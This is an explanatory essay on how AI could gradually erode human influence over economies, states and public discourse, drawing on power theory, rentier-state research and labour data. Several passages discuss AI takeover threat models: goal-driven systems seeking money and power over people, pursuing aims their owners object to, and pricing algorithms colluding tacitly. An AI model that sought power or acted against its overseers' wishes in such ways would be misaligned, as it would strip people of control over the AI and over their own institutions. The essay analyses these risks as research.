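# How AI systems could reduce human influence over the economy, institutions and public discourse

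## What influence is and three ways people can lose it

People influence a society by controlling money and other resources, holding positions in its institutions, and affecting what others believe and talk about. AI systems now do some of the work through which people exert this influence, such as setting prices, screening job applicants, drafting documents and software, and choosing which posts and articles people see. Some of these systems are AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and act through tools such as email, payments or code. The wishes of the people who did this work had some effect on how it turned out, and when an AI system takes over, that effect can shrink, pass to someone else or disappear.

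Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) hypothesise in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them in its work, without any sudden takeover. Much of the writing on the dangers of AI concerns such a takeover, in which a very capable system outmanoeuvres the people around it. To judge whether the gradual loss has begun in a given shop, ministry or newspaper, we need a definition of influence that applies to individual decisions.

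### The counterfactual test

A person or group's influence over an outcome is how much the outcome would have changed if they had wanted something else they could plausibly have wanted, with all other circumstances the same. If the outcome would have been the same for every plausible alternative, they had no influence over it.

Suppose a town council closes the library on Saturdays to save money, and one resident is pleased. The council would have closed it even if the resident had wanted it open, so the resident got the preferred result without influencing it. The chair of the finance committee did have influence, because the chair could have found the money, and the library would have stayed open if the chair had wanted it to.

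"Everything else" covers other people's wants and the rules and resources in play, but not other people's reactions. If the chair would have persuaded two colleagues to change their votes, those changes are part of the chair's influence. A group's influence is not the sum of its members' influence, because one voter in a landslide has practically no influence over the result, while the majority acting together has a great deal. People can also influence an outcome by shaping what others want. If an advertising campaign produced the chair's wish, the chair still has influence, but so does the advertiser, because a different campaign would have led to a different wish and through it to a different outcome.

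### Power to, power over, and being well off

The most widely used definition of power is also counterfactual. The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Fuchs and Lederer (2007) quote this definition in *The Power of Business* as the clearest statement of an actor-centred view that treats power as one actor's direct effect on another.

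In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) distinguishes this "power over" from "power to", the ability to get things done. Lazar gives three ways for A to exercise power over B: by affecting how well B's life goes, by changing B's options, or by changing B's beliefs and desires. Breaking B's arm directly makes B's life worse. Threatening to break it unless B hands over company secrets removes the option of staying silent unharmed. Showing B evidence that disclosure would benefit society acts on B's beliefs. How serious such power is depends on its degree (how large and robust the effects are), its scope (how much of B's life it reaches) and its concentration (how many people A has power over). Lazar points out that even weak effects on individuals can add up, since shifting each voter in an evenly divided electorate by a fraction of a per cent could have a very large effect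 overall.

Influence in the counterfactual sense is the ability to make an outcome follow what one wants. It is one kind of "power to", and people often get it by having "power over" others. But much "power to" brings no influence. Someone with a cheap AI tutor, legal adviser and illustrator can do far more than before, yet may have no more effect on what the companies behind those services decide.

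People can be well off without having any influence. Residents of a company town with good schools and free clinics may live better than anyone nearby but have no say in what the company does with the town. Low-paid dockers, by contrast, have a large influence on trade if they can close a port by striking. In *Power analysis*, Guzzini (2010) discusses the charge that some theories commit the "benefit fallacy" of inferring power from rewards, when a free-rider can profit from an arrangement and still be at its mercy. Guzzini nevertheless holds that if a system keeps favouring the same people, any account of who rules in it should include that fact, even if those people neither built the system nor control it. A rising standard of living is therefore weak evidence that people still have influence, but a persistent gap between winners and losers is a reason to look for who has more of it.

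### Resources, institutions and discourse

Influence has different supports, and AI can weaken one while leaving the others standing.

*Resource power* comes from controlling money, property, labour, energy or computing power. A shopper who switches bakeries uses a little of it. *Institutional power* comes from a position in the rules, procedures and dependencies through which an organisation or state makes decisions. A school secretary who draws up the governors' agenda has some, and so does the only engineer who understands the payroll system, whatever their title. *Discursive power* is influence over what people believe, value, discuss and take for granted. A neighbour exercises it by bringing up speeding cars until the whole street thinks of the road as dangerous.

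A second thought experiment helps to tell the three apart. Suppose a person loses first their money, then their post, and then their ability to be heard and believed, with each restored before the next is taken away. The loss that ends their influence shows what it depended on. The secretary loses the hold on the agenda only when moved to another post, and the neighbour loses influence only when nobody hears or believes what the neighbour says. In many real cases, more than one of these losses would end the influence. A newspaper owner buys the paper with money, picks the editor by right of position, and reaches readers through what the paper prints. An ordinary job also combines the three, since it pays a wage, gives the worker a step in a procedure that others cannot skip, and gives the worker's opinion some standing. An employer who replaces the worker with an AI agent may end all three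 at once.

### Where the three forms come from

The division comes from a long argument over Dahl's work. Dahl and colleagues studied who won open disputes in New Haven, Connecticut, and concluded that no single elite ruled the city, because different groups won on different issues. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that a powerful group can also control the agenda and keep a grievance from ever coming up, which a researcher who counts wins in open disputes will miss. In *Power: A Radical View*, Steven Lukes added a third dimension, shaping wants. The powerful may lead others to want what suits the powerful, so that no conflict arises.

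Agenda control is close to institutional power, and the shaping of wants is close to discursive power. None of Lukes's dimensions matches resource power, because he sorted power by where an observer must look for it rather than by its source. Money, for example, can win a vote, keep an item off an agenda or pay for propaganda.

A well-known weakness of Lukes's third dimension is that when people seem content, an observer has trouble telling whether power produced their contentment. James Scott, who studied slavery, serfdom and untouchability, argued that subordinate people mostly act out consent in public and dissent out of sight, so their wants have changed less than the theory implies. Similarly, when someone gladly leaves a choice to a chatbot, it is hard to tell from outside whether they thought it over or came to want this through months of using the product.

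Susan Strange, a scholar of international political economy, approached power through its effects. She defined "structural power" as the power to shape the structures within which states, firms and professionals have to operate. Gwynn, in *Trade as a Secondary Structure*, quotes her four sources of it: control over security, over production, over credit, and over knowledge, beliefs and ideas. The article *Strangely inspired* stresses that, for Strange, these sources interact and intersect. Guzzini points out that structural power includes unintended effects. This matters for AI because a firm that adopts an AI system to save money may change the terms on which a whole trade works without meaning to.

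The most systematic scheme is that of Barnett and Duvall (2005), in *Power in International Politics*. They cross two distinctions. Power may work through the interactions of actors who already exist, or through the relations that make actors what they are in the first place; and in either case the connection may be direct or diffuse. This gives four types:

- *Compulsory power* is direct control by one actor over another, as when someone points a gun and gives an order.
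- *Institutional power* is indirect control through rules and procedures that stand between the parties. Institutions set up at one time can go on favouring some people long afterwards, in ways their founders never planned.
- *Structural power* lies in paired positions that exist only in relation to each other, such as capital and labour, and that carry unequal capacities. (Strange used the same words for something else.)
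- *Productive power* works through shared systems of meaning. Once people sort countries into "civilized" and "rogue" states, the labels themselves enlarge what some can do and narrow what others can.

Barnett and Duvall add that an institution completely dominated by one actor is just that actor's instrument, and its power over others is compulsory. This qualification helps with AI cases, where a company's internal approval process may look like a set of neutral rules but only put the owner's wishes in writing.

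Fuchs and Lederer, writing on corporations, come closest to the three-part division. They distinguish instrumental power (lobbying and campaign finance), structural power, and discursive power, which rests on ideas. Structural power includes the leverage a company has because it could move its investment elsewhere. The company need never voice this threat, so researchers may find no trace of the power. Structural power also includes the ability of actors who control pivotal networks and resources to make and enforce rules themselves, in place of those with the formal right to decide, as when an industry writes its own standards. Their category of structural power therefore overlaps with both resource and institutional power as defined above.

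*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) lists five kinds of power in a scheme written for AI: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. It treats some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. Economic power in this scheme matches resource power. Authoritative power overlaps with institutional power but is narrower, because others must accept the actor's legitimacy; the lone payroll engineer can hold up everyone's wages without such authority. Epistemic power (control of data and information systems) and narrative power (shaping how people interpret the facts) both fall under discursive power. *The Digital Gorilla* describes AI's power today as clearest in these two.

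| Scheme | Resource power | Institutional power | Discursive power | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lukes | no counterpart | agenda control | shaping of wants | winning open conflicts, by whatever means |
| Strange | production, credit | no single counterpart | knowledge | security |
| Barnett and Duvall | compulsory power through material means; structural power | institutional power | productive power | compulsory power through violence |
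| Fuchs and Lederer | instrumental power; mobile investment | agenda-setting and rule-setting | discursive power | none |
| Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues | economic | authoritative | epistemic, narrative | physical |

The last column shows what using only three forms leaves out or blurs. Physical force, the ability to hurt, confine or shut people out, fits none of them well. Money buys weapons and a chain of command directs them, but an armed group can get its way over people who owe it nothing, reject its authority and disbelieve everything it says. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues count robotics and AI control of physical infrastructure as physical force. Leaving force out matters little for a shop or an online discussion, but it would be a serious omission for armies and police, because soldiers who can refuse an order have influence over a ruler that a fleet of drones may not have. Merging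 epistemic with narrative power also hides a distinction, since the person who keeps a database is often not the person who tells a story about its contents.

### Formal and effective control

People can keep a place in an institution but lose the influence that came with it. *Formal control* is the recognised right to make or approve a decision. *Effective control* is the practical ability to determine the decision, whoever holds the formal right.

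A loan officer who must approve 300 AI recommendations in a working day has about a minute and a half for each. The officer has formal control over every loan. But if the officer had wanted to turn down the riskier half of the applicants and lacked the time, information or standing to do so, and the bank would have made the same loans, effective control lies elsewhere. However, if the officer wrote the lending criteria that the system applies and could rewrite them at short notice, the officer controls the loans as a class, even without looking closely at any of them.

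Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe two British cases that differ on this point. An automated system at the Department for Work and Pensions wrongly flagged around 200,000 legitimate benefit claims as possible fraud. Claimants had no meaningful way to contest a flag, because frontline staff relied on the system's opaque outputs. The staff kept their jobs but had very little power to decide. In 2020, after the pandemic caused school exams to be cancelled, the government used an algorithm to assign A-level grades, and it marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools. Public anger forced ministers to drop it and return to teachers' assessments. Teachers had lost control over individual grades, but ministers could still decide whether to use the algorithm, and the public had enough influence over ministers to get it withdrawn.

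The exam case also shows *reversibility*, meaning whether, how quickly and how easily people can take a decision or role back from an AI system. Teachers still knew how to assess their pupils, so people could quickly take the decision back. According to the same paper, this takes longer once organisations have redesigned their procedures around a system's outputs and built other technology that relies on it continuing to run.

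### Where lost influence goes

Suppose a city's supermarkets let AI systems set their prices. The price of bread rises, and shoppers find that complaining and bargain-hunting affect it less than before. The influence they lost may have gone to any of three places.

The influence may have gone to *an AI system with aims of its own*. Nick Bostrom, Joseph Carlsmith and Eliezer Yudkowsky are the writers most associated with this possibility. They start from the idea that some AI systems will choose actions because those actions promote a goal. Money, technology and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals may all seek them. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that the goals are ones people would endorse. In the supermarket example, the pricing system would pursue something its owner did not ask for and would object to.

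It may have gone to *the people who own or configure the AI*, here the supermarket's management. Lazar's criterion for whether they or the system hold the power is effective control. The people who design or deploy a system have the power while it remains under their effective control, but perhaps the system has it if it works from its own learning at a speed and scale beyond that control. Lazar applies this criterion differently in two works. *Automatic Authorities* calls chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases of systems that exercise power over their users. In the lecture *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) says that relations between a person and a bot still reduce to relations with the people who design or deploy it, but that generative AI may change this in future. The counterfactual test supports the lecture's view wherever a company can change a chatbot's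 behaviour for everyone by changing its instructions or training.

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, also examine how some people could gain power relative to others. They expect the power of a person or firm to depend on the availability, quality and number of agents they can use. Someone who runs many agents in parallel is more like an employer than a person with a better tool. Once agents bargain with each other for their users, the owner of the weaker agent may get the worse deal. The paper also describes how cheap, capable agents could instead help poorer people compare prices, fill in forms and claim the state benefits they are owed.

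Lost influence may also have gone to *a competitive process that nobody steers*, the destination that Kulveit and colleagues stress. A company that insists on close human oversight will be slower and more expensive than rivals that do without it, and customers and investors will leave. Each manager may dislike the result and still have to go along with it. Changing what any one manager wants would not change the outcome, because a competitor would take the business of any company that held out. Nobody else gains the influence lost this way, so there is less of it in total. Sharp and colleagues mention a small-scale example from research on pricing algorithms, which can learn to keep prices above the competitive level through tacit collusion, even if no individual seller asked for that.

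We can tell the three apart by asking whose wishes or goals would change the outcome. If the price of bread would change with the owner's wishes, the owner has the influence. If it would change with the system's own goals but not with the owner's wishes, the system has the influence. If it would change with neither, competition is setting the price. The answer can depend on the size of the group. All the supermarkets together, or a legislature, could still lower the price, so people keep some influence over a competitive process as long as they can act jointly. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this safeguard will hold, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend part of the profit on influencing lawmakers and public opinion.

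In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe AI as a new actor. They count a system as an actor when others must organise their behaviour around it, must treat its outputs as decisions, and cannot easily bypass it. A bank's fraud detector meets that description for a customer whose account is frozen, even though the bank's directors may still be able to retune it in an afternoon. The criterion therefore identifies who has lost influence, but not who has gained it.

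### Whether AI's gain is people's loss

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) shows that AI systems becoming powerful does not by itself mean that people will lose power. Many arguments about AI move directly from the first claim to the second, and so confuse two senses of power. Goal-driven systems have reason to seek "power to", which includes money, technology and anything else that helps with many goals. Gaining it need not leave anyone else worse off. A researcher who cures cancer grows rich and leaves other people more capable as well. Only "power over" always involves a loss for someone else, and even then the loss need not be a wrong. A good basketball coach has power over the team, by consent and for its benefit, and nobody would call the players disempowered.

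Bales then asks what would repair it, and distinguishes three kinds of loss people might suffer. *Domination* means being subject to illegitimate power. *Incapacitation* means losing the ability to build a good life. *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

One way to repair the argument is to claim that AI systems would seek power over people, either to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. This works only if the systems are strong enough to dominate people but not so strong that they have little use for human labour and little to fear from human resistance. It also works best if force gains more than trade, which is often not true between nations. Another way is to claim that AI systems would harm people while gaining or using power, for example by taking scarce land and energy. This depends almost entirely on how far-reaching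 the systems' goals are. A system that must advise on a single share trade within the next minute needs almost no resources, while one that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, could always use more.

Bales concluded that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if one grants Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's assumptions, but that the arguments for those assumptions were speculative and the question was open. AI systems have become much more capable since 2024, which strengthens the premises about capability but does little to settle the premise about how far their goals reach.

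The paper deals with AI systems that actively seize power. It sets aside people who use AI to disempower others and a world that grows too complex for people to steer, but its central distinction still applies to both. An AI system that designs new drugs adds to what a company can do without necessarily taking a decision away from anyone. An AI system that sets rents in place of a housing officer does reduce the officer's influence, provided the rents no longer vary with what the officer wants. In an intermediate case, a payment needs approval from both the officer and the system, so the officer can still stop a payment but can no longer push one through alone. A report that an AI system has gained some capability or budget therefore does not show that people have lost influence. Showing that requires finding an outcome that used to respond to their wishes and no longer does.

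### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people's share of influence falls, although they may live well. Wages fall towards zero as a share of national income, but people draw on investments, state payments or a universal basic income. The economy grows fast, and AI systems control a growing share of its resources and decisions. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can no longer secure even basic needs. AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable even though the economy is rich by standard measures.

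Bales gives an extreme example of the first without the second. Humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources and runs a flourishing society there, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy and people have no say in it. Bales accepts that some people would not call this disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues would consider it an enormous loss of human potential if people could no longer direct the economy to their own ends, even if they stayed as comfortable as they are now.

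This disagreement is partly about whether influence is worth having apart from what it secures, and partly about stability. People without influence stay comfortable only as long as someone else, or some process, keeps them so, and they cannot correct the situation if that changes. Kulveit and colleagues think it probably would change, since in their view economies and states have served people largely because they depended on human work.

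## Oil-funded states and the claim that institutions serve the people they need

Governments that tax wages and keep armies need people to work and serve. Kulveit and colleagues base their hypothesis on this dependence, which they think AI could end. Nobody can test the claim directly, because no economy or state has yet been able to do without people. The closest substitute is to study governments funded by oil, which need comparatively little from their citizens.

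### Votes, purchases and the need for human work

People keep large institutions responsive partly on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. But institutions also have to respond to people because people staff them. A state that wants a productive economy has to educate its workers. Officials use their own judgement when they apply a rule, and police officers may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence may do more than elections to make states serve their citizens, and that people overlook it because it has always been there.

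Their economic example is a cup of coffee. Someone in a rich city can buy one because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas work for money, and the buyer has money because somebody pays for the buyer's work too. None of them needs to care about the others. For states, they cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that governments became more inclusive as they came to rely on their subjects for taxes and soldiers. They also cite South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments had to invest in schooling and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later.

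Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that machines could not do. AI may compete with people in nearly all mental work, including most of the new jobs they would move to. Employers would then have reasons to switch to AI even without pressure from cheaper rivals. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a new accountant takes years to train. The firm must also pay social security contributions for its staff and provide a minimum wage and a safe workplace, but it has few such obligations towards software. If students and firms expect AI to take over a trade, they stop paying to learn or teach it, and people fall further behind the machines.

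The economy as a whole could drift away from what people want even if no AI system sought power and every system did what its operator asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

### Wages, spending and hiring in the United States

Kulveit and colleagues cite two US figures to show how much the economy depends on people. Pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent of gross domestic product, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. These add up to more than 100 per cent because the first divides GDP by who receives the income and the second by who buys the output. People earn most of the income by working and spend most of it as consumers, so they largely determine what businesses produce.

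A simplified calculation shows what would happen if the loop weakened. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 in wages, all of which workers spend. AI then triples output to 300, while wages stay at 60. Workers can buy as much as before, but their purchases fall from three-fifths of output to one-fifth, so businesses have less reason to care what they want. In practice, people also spend profits, pensions and state benefits, so consumer spending would fall less than wages as a share of output. It would then depend on government payments and on who owned the companies, though economists and AI researchers dispute whether owning capital would protect people for long.

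Wages might not fall early enough to serve as a warning. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model, based on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which pay rises during the early stages of automation and then collapses before AI can do every task. If the model is right, a period of good wages is compatible with the hypothesis.

They describe the labour share as remarkably stable for over a century, but its stability depends on the measure. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics series for businesses outside farming, the share fell from a little over 60 per cent in 2000 to about 56 per cent in the early 2010s, when no AI system could do general office work. In 2025 it dropped below 55 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Economists have blamed imports, weaker unions, the dominance of a few large firms and older kinds of automation. The fall fits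 the hypothesis, but most of it happened too early for recent AI to have caused it.

Evidence on hiring is more specific to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses records from the payroll company ADP to track employment by age and occupation. From late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. The gap remained when the economists compared workers within the same firms, so a general slump at technology companies cannot easily explain it. In Denmark, however, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked worker surveys to official employment records and found practically no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. Both studies end before the most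 capable AI agents came into use, so neither measures those agents' effect on hiring.

A fall in the hiring of beginners could reduce human influence by more than its size suggests. People who are never hired have no work to withhold. A profession that stops training young people will also have fewer experienced workers in ten years, so employers who want to take the work back from AI may find nobody to do it.

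### Why state support might not be enough

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, would shift the burden from the economy to the state. A government that relies on income tax loses revenue if its workers strike, emigrate or evade. If it instead collected most of its revenue from five AI companies and paid every citizen a monthly benefit, a general strike would barely reduce its revenue, while a cut in the benefit could ruin most households. Economic leverage would have shifted from citizens to the government.

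Kulveit and colleagues see the same difficulty in other remedies. A government that protects public debate from AI-made propaganda gains power over what citizens read. If citizens get more direct control over the government, anyone able to sway public opinion has more to gain by doing so. Harm can also spread between business, politics and public opinion. The tobacco industry, for example, used its profits for decades to influence legislation and attitudes to smoking.

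Votes may matter more than the argument implies. Pensioners in many democracies rely on the state for much of their income and could not hurt it by striking, yet politicians compete hard for their support. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day and so have a reason to defend pensions. A population made up almost entirely of benefit recipients would have no such allies. Oil states provide some evidence on whether votes and laws can hold a government to account when it does not need its citizens' money.

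### What oil income does to governments

Political scientists call a country a *rentier state* if its government gets a large part of its income from abroad without taxing its people's work. In the economist Hazem Beblawi's definition, foreigners pay the money directly to the state, and only a few people help generate it. The governments of Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Libya have at times received more than half their revenue from oil. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as an example of governments that become more independent of their citizens as they need them less. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine developed the comparison in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series, which argues that governments and companies that rely on AI for their income would lose their reason to invest in people.

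Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, statistically tested the older claim about oil. Earlier research had concentrated on the Middle East. Nearly every government there had been authoritarian since independence, so it was hard to separate the effect of oil from that of religion, culture or colonial history. Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, measured reliance on oil as fuel exports divided by GDP, and examined whether more reliant countries were less democratic after controlling for income, religion and other differences.

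Oil-exporting states tended to be less democratic, and the pattern held outside the Middle East too. It was stronger in poor countries than in rich ones. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of farm products did not. This contrast fits the claim that institutions serve the people they need fairly well. Growing cotton or coffee for export takes many workers, and most of the money goes to private growers, while an oilfield employs few people and its income goes largely to the treasury.

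Ross tested three explanations and found at least limited support for each:

- *The rentier effect.* The government taxes people lightly, so they have less reason to demand a say, and it spends freely on patronage to keep them content.
- *The repression effect.* Oil money pays for police and security forces.
- *The modernization effect.* Growth based on oil fails to bring the social and cultural changes that tend to produce democracy.

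Only the part of the rentier effect that concerns taxation closely matches the argument about AI. A ruler who uses oil money to hire more police still depends on people. Some historical work supports the link between taxation and representation. Jill Crystal found that the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to their merchants after the discovery of oil, and Laurie Brand argued that pressure for representation grew in Jordan when foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad fell in the 1980s. But Ross also quotes John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that governments account for how they used the money. Heavy taxes caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but not pressure for democracy.

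Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, disputed the link between natural resources and authoritarianism. Their main objection was that comparisons between countries can confuse cause and effect. A badly governed country may rely on oil because it has failed to build any other industry, so comparing it with a well-governed country would wrongly suggest that oil caused the bad government. Haber and Menaldo therefore assembled data going back to 1800 and followed the same countries over time. They found no sign that countries became more authoritarian as they came to rely more on resources, and many of their results pointed towards a small benefit for democracy.

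In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2012) reanalysed the same data by period. They accepted that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but found a pronounced effect from about 1980. Their explanation is that foreign companies kept most of the profits until governments in developing countries took control of their oil industries in the 1970s. Limiting a claim to later years after it has failed a test warrants some suspicion. However, the takeover was a large and well-documented change, and it is the change that should matter if the effect comes from income that reaches the government without passing through its people.

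Other evidence suggests that oil's political effects vary from place to place. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by Thad Dunning on Latin America, where oil-rich countries have on average been more democratic than their neighbours and dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies. Treisman (2010) concluded in *Oil and Democracy in Russia* that in a country with an established oil industry, even a large rise in oil income has only a minor effect on the form of government. Ross still found many unresolved questions in a later review, *Politics of the resource curse*, and called for new data, including data from within countries.

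Since the 1970s, oil income has probably helped some authoritarian governments resist pressure for democracy. This does not establish the stronger claim Kulveit and colleagues need, that a government already answering to voters will stop doing so once it no longer needs their taxes.

### Norway and Botswana

Norway ranked sixteenth in the world for reliance on oil in Ross's index, between Syria and Iran, with fuel exports worth about 13 per cent of GDP in 1995. It nevertheless remained one of the world's most secure democracies, with generous public services and a large state fund that invests oil income abroad for future generations.

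One explanation is that Norway's institutions already answered to the public when the oil money came. Norwegians had voted, organised unions and run an honest civil service for generations before anyone found commercial quantities of oil there in 1969, and these institutions decided how to use the money. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural resources curse or blessing*, asks why countries such as Norway and Botswana have done well when others with great resource wealth have not, and links the worst economic results to corruption and a weak rule of law. If this is right, countries that want to keep human influence should strengthen their institutions before AI income arrives.

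However, Norway still needed its people, because it continued to tax wages and purchases heavily and most of its economy outside the oil industry ran on human work. Its example shows that a democracy can absorb a large windfall while it still depends on its citizens, but not what would happen if that dependence ended.

Botswana fits the dependence claim less well. It ranked first in Ross's index of reliance on non-fuel minerals, with exports of them worth about 35 per cent of GDP. Prospectors found its diamonds in 1967, a year after independence, and it has held multiparty elections ever since. In 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed for 58 years. So a state that draws much of its income from mining can stay answerable to voters, although Botswana too needs people to run its ministries, schools and army.

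### Where oil is a poor guide to AI

In one respect, the danger from AI is probably greater than the example of oil states suggests. Every oil state has needed officials to collect and spend the money and soldiers to guard it, and a ruler who neglects them risks a coup. Kulveit and colleagues note that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. AI systems could do much of that work, including detecting protests before they start. A government could then depend less on its citizens than any oil state has.

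The comparison fits badly in other respects. Oil income usually goes to the government, which owns the oil or can tax it easily because nobody can move an oilfield. AI income goes first to companies, which can threaten to build their next data centre elsewhere. A government that depends on these companies may answer to their owners, which is a different problem from a government that answers to nobody. Ross makes a related point about money that migrant workers send home. Like oil income, it comes from abroad, but it goes directly to families, so its political effects differ.

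Many countries would receive little AI income. If foreign AI services replaced a country's office workers, its government could lose income tax without gaining comparable new revenue. It would have poorer citizens and no windfall to spend on keeping their loyalty, so its behavior would be hard to predict from that of rentier states.

Finally, an AI system might help a citizen who wants to question the government's budget, whereas oil can't do so directly. Some objections to the hypothesis start from this difference.

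### Strikes, protests and other resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in the scenario hardly fight back. In Jedlička's reading, all of the many feedback loops that Kulveit and colleagues describe make matters worse. Real societies also produce opposing reactions. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. More recently, people have gone on hunger strike against AI development and tried to sabotage AI models by planting bad training data, and American screenwriters have gone on strike partly over how studios may use AI.

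Jedlička expects more of this, because AI threatens highly skilled professionals who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. Public beliefs about AI could matter as much as its actual effects, since redundancies blamed on AI may have the same political effect even if a bad business decision caused them. Jedlička imagines a conflict between a bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and another of people who have lost jobs or independence to it. People would still determine much of what happened in that conflict, though some would do so at the expense of others.

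Countries may also take different paths. Jedlička thinks that the European Union, with its stronger labour protection and social insurance, may absorb job losses more peacefully than the United States, and that the Chinese Communist Party can control the use of AI and what people hear about it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a disempowerment that would be global and permanent, which assumes that such differences will gradually disappear.

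The history of resistance is only partly reassuring. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in 2023 by striking while studios still needed people to write scripts. Strikes depend on employers needing workers, and the hypothesis expects that need to disappear. Resistance is therefore more likely to succeed early, before employers and governments have working substitutes for people. Early resistance could also produce laws and contracts that last after the bargaining power behind them has weakened. Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt mostly to suggest that AI surveillance could prevent it, and Jedlička is right that they give little attention to what happens before then.

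### Institutions that change slowly

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will set the pace at which society changes. For example, AI may greatly speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which take years because of safety risks and regulation. They see existing institutions as an important source of stability in a turbulent period, provided that people reform them.

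People often have influence at the points where such delays occur. A regulator can refuse a drug, a hospital can decline to buy a system, and a professional body can insist that one of its members sign the diagnosis. These decisions do not necessarily put anyone at a competitive disadvantage. If the law requires every hospital in a country to keep a doctor in charge, a hospital that complies loses nothing to its local rivals. Competitive pressure returns when rivals operate under different laws, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that the strongest economies could be those that have done least to keep people in control.

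Slow change may still lead to the same outcome. Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual losses, and their argument does not require institutions to give way within a few years. Slower change does give people time to notice a loss and reverse it. Kapoor and colleagues do not want to preserve every obstacle. For instance, they want to know whether computer simulation could make drug testing faster. Such a reform could save many lives, but it could also remove a stage at which somebody was able to say no, so its effect on human influence depends on who controls the faster procedure.

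### AI agents that represent people

People might keep their influence even if nobody needed their labour, provided every citizen had an AI agent that knew their interests, read every government consultation and negotiated for them as fast as the other side's machines. *Building Political Superintelligence* makes a similarly optimistic case that AI, properly shaped, could give everyone expert political help and make representatives more faithful to those they represent. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, describes how citizens could use agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements. Such checks now take time and expertise that few voters have. Page also describes a bad scenario in which the state uses the technology to watch its citizens, much as in George Orwell's *1984*.

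Kulveit and colleagues list faithful AI delegates among the possible remedies. The counterfactual test supports this remedy up to a point. If a person's wishes changed, a faithful delegate would argue for something else, and if that changed the outcome, the person would have influence over it.

An AI agent can only use the bargaining power its user has. A thousand tenants with excellent agents can get better terms from a landlord who needs their rent, but they might still lose, however well the agents argued, if the landlord could earn more by turning the building into a data centre. Agents are more promising in elections, because a vote counts whether or not others need the voter's work. They would therefore help most where people still have enforceable rights, and would be a poor replacement for those rights. They would also have to keep acting for the user when the company that ran them,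 or the government that regulated it, wanted something different.

### Fewer people in charge of larger organisations

AI systems could leave far fewer people with influence, even if the systems never acquire any of their own. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) reaches this conclusion from the kinds of jobs that AI can do. He starts with the covid-19 pandemic, which divided workers into "networkers", who could do their jobs from home over the internet, and "caretakers", who had to be physically present to look after something. Networkers receive text, data and images, apply what they know and send out material of the same kinds. Companies can in principle train AI systems to do any such job, given enough examples of experts doing it.

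Networkers also help to run large organisations. Motors replaced human muscle, while electrical communication made human judgement more useful by carrying information over long distances. As a result, a large, educated middle class emerged in the twentieth century to process information for companies and governments, and Myerson thinks this class may have helped democracy to spread. AI could reverse the trend. If administration needs fewer paid staff, organisations can grow larger while fewer people direct them, and many displaced workers would move back to local caretaking work.

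Education might also suffer, because people have less reason to pay for training if employers pay less for human intelligence. Firms have reason to prefer machines, since an employee who learns a valuable skill can ask for more money or leave. Myerson suggests taxing AI to subsidise human education, especially where so many jobs have disappeared that children grow up without seeing adults do work they might do themselves.

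Myerson thinks concentrated economic power will undermine democratic institutions unless people strengthen the local foundations of those institutions. Myerson's earlier research on federalism helps explain why local government could make a difference. Voters who distrust their national leaders need a credible replacement, and a mayor or governor who has run a place well can point to that record. Caretaking work is another reason to look to local government, because towns would still need the people who do it.

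Local offices would help only if they had money and powers of their own. A mayor whose budget comes from a national government funded by taxes on a handful of AI companies has little more leverage than a citizen who lives on a state benefit.

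## Shops and cafés run by AI agents

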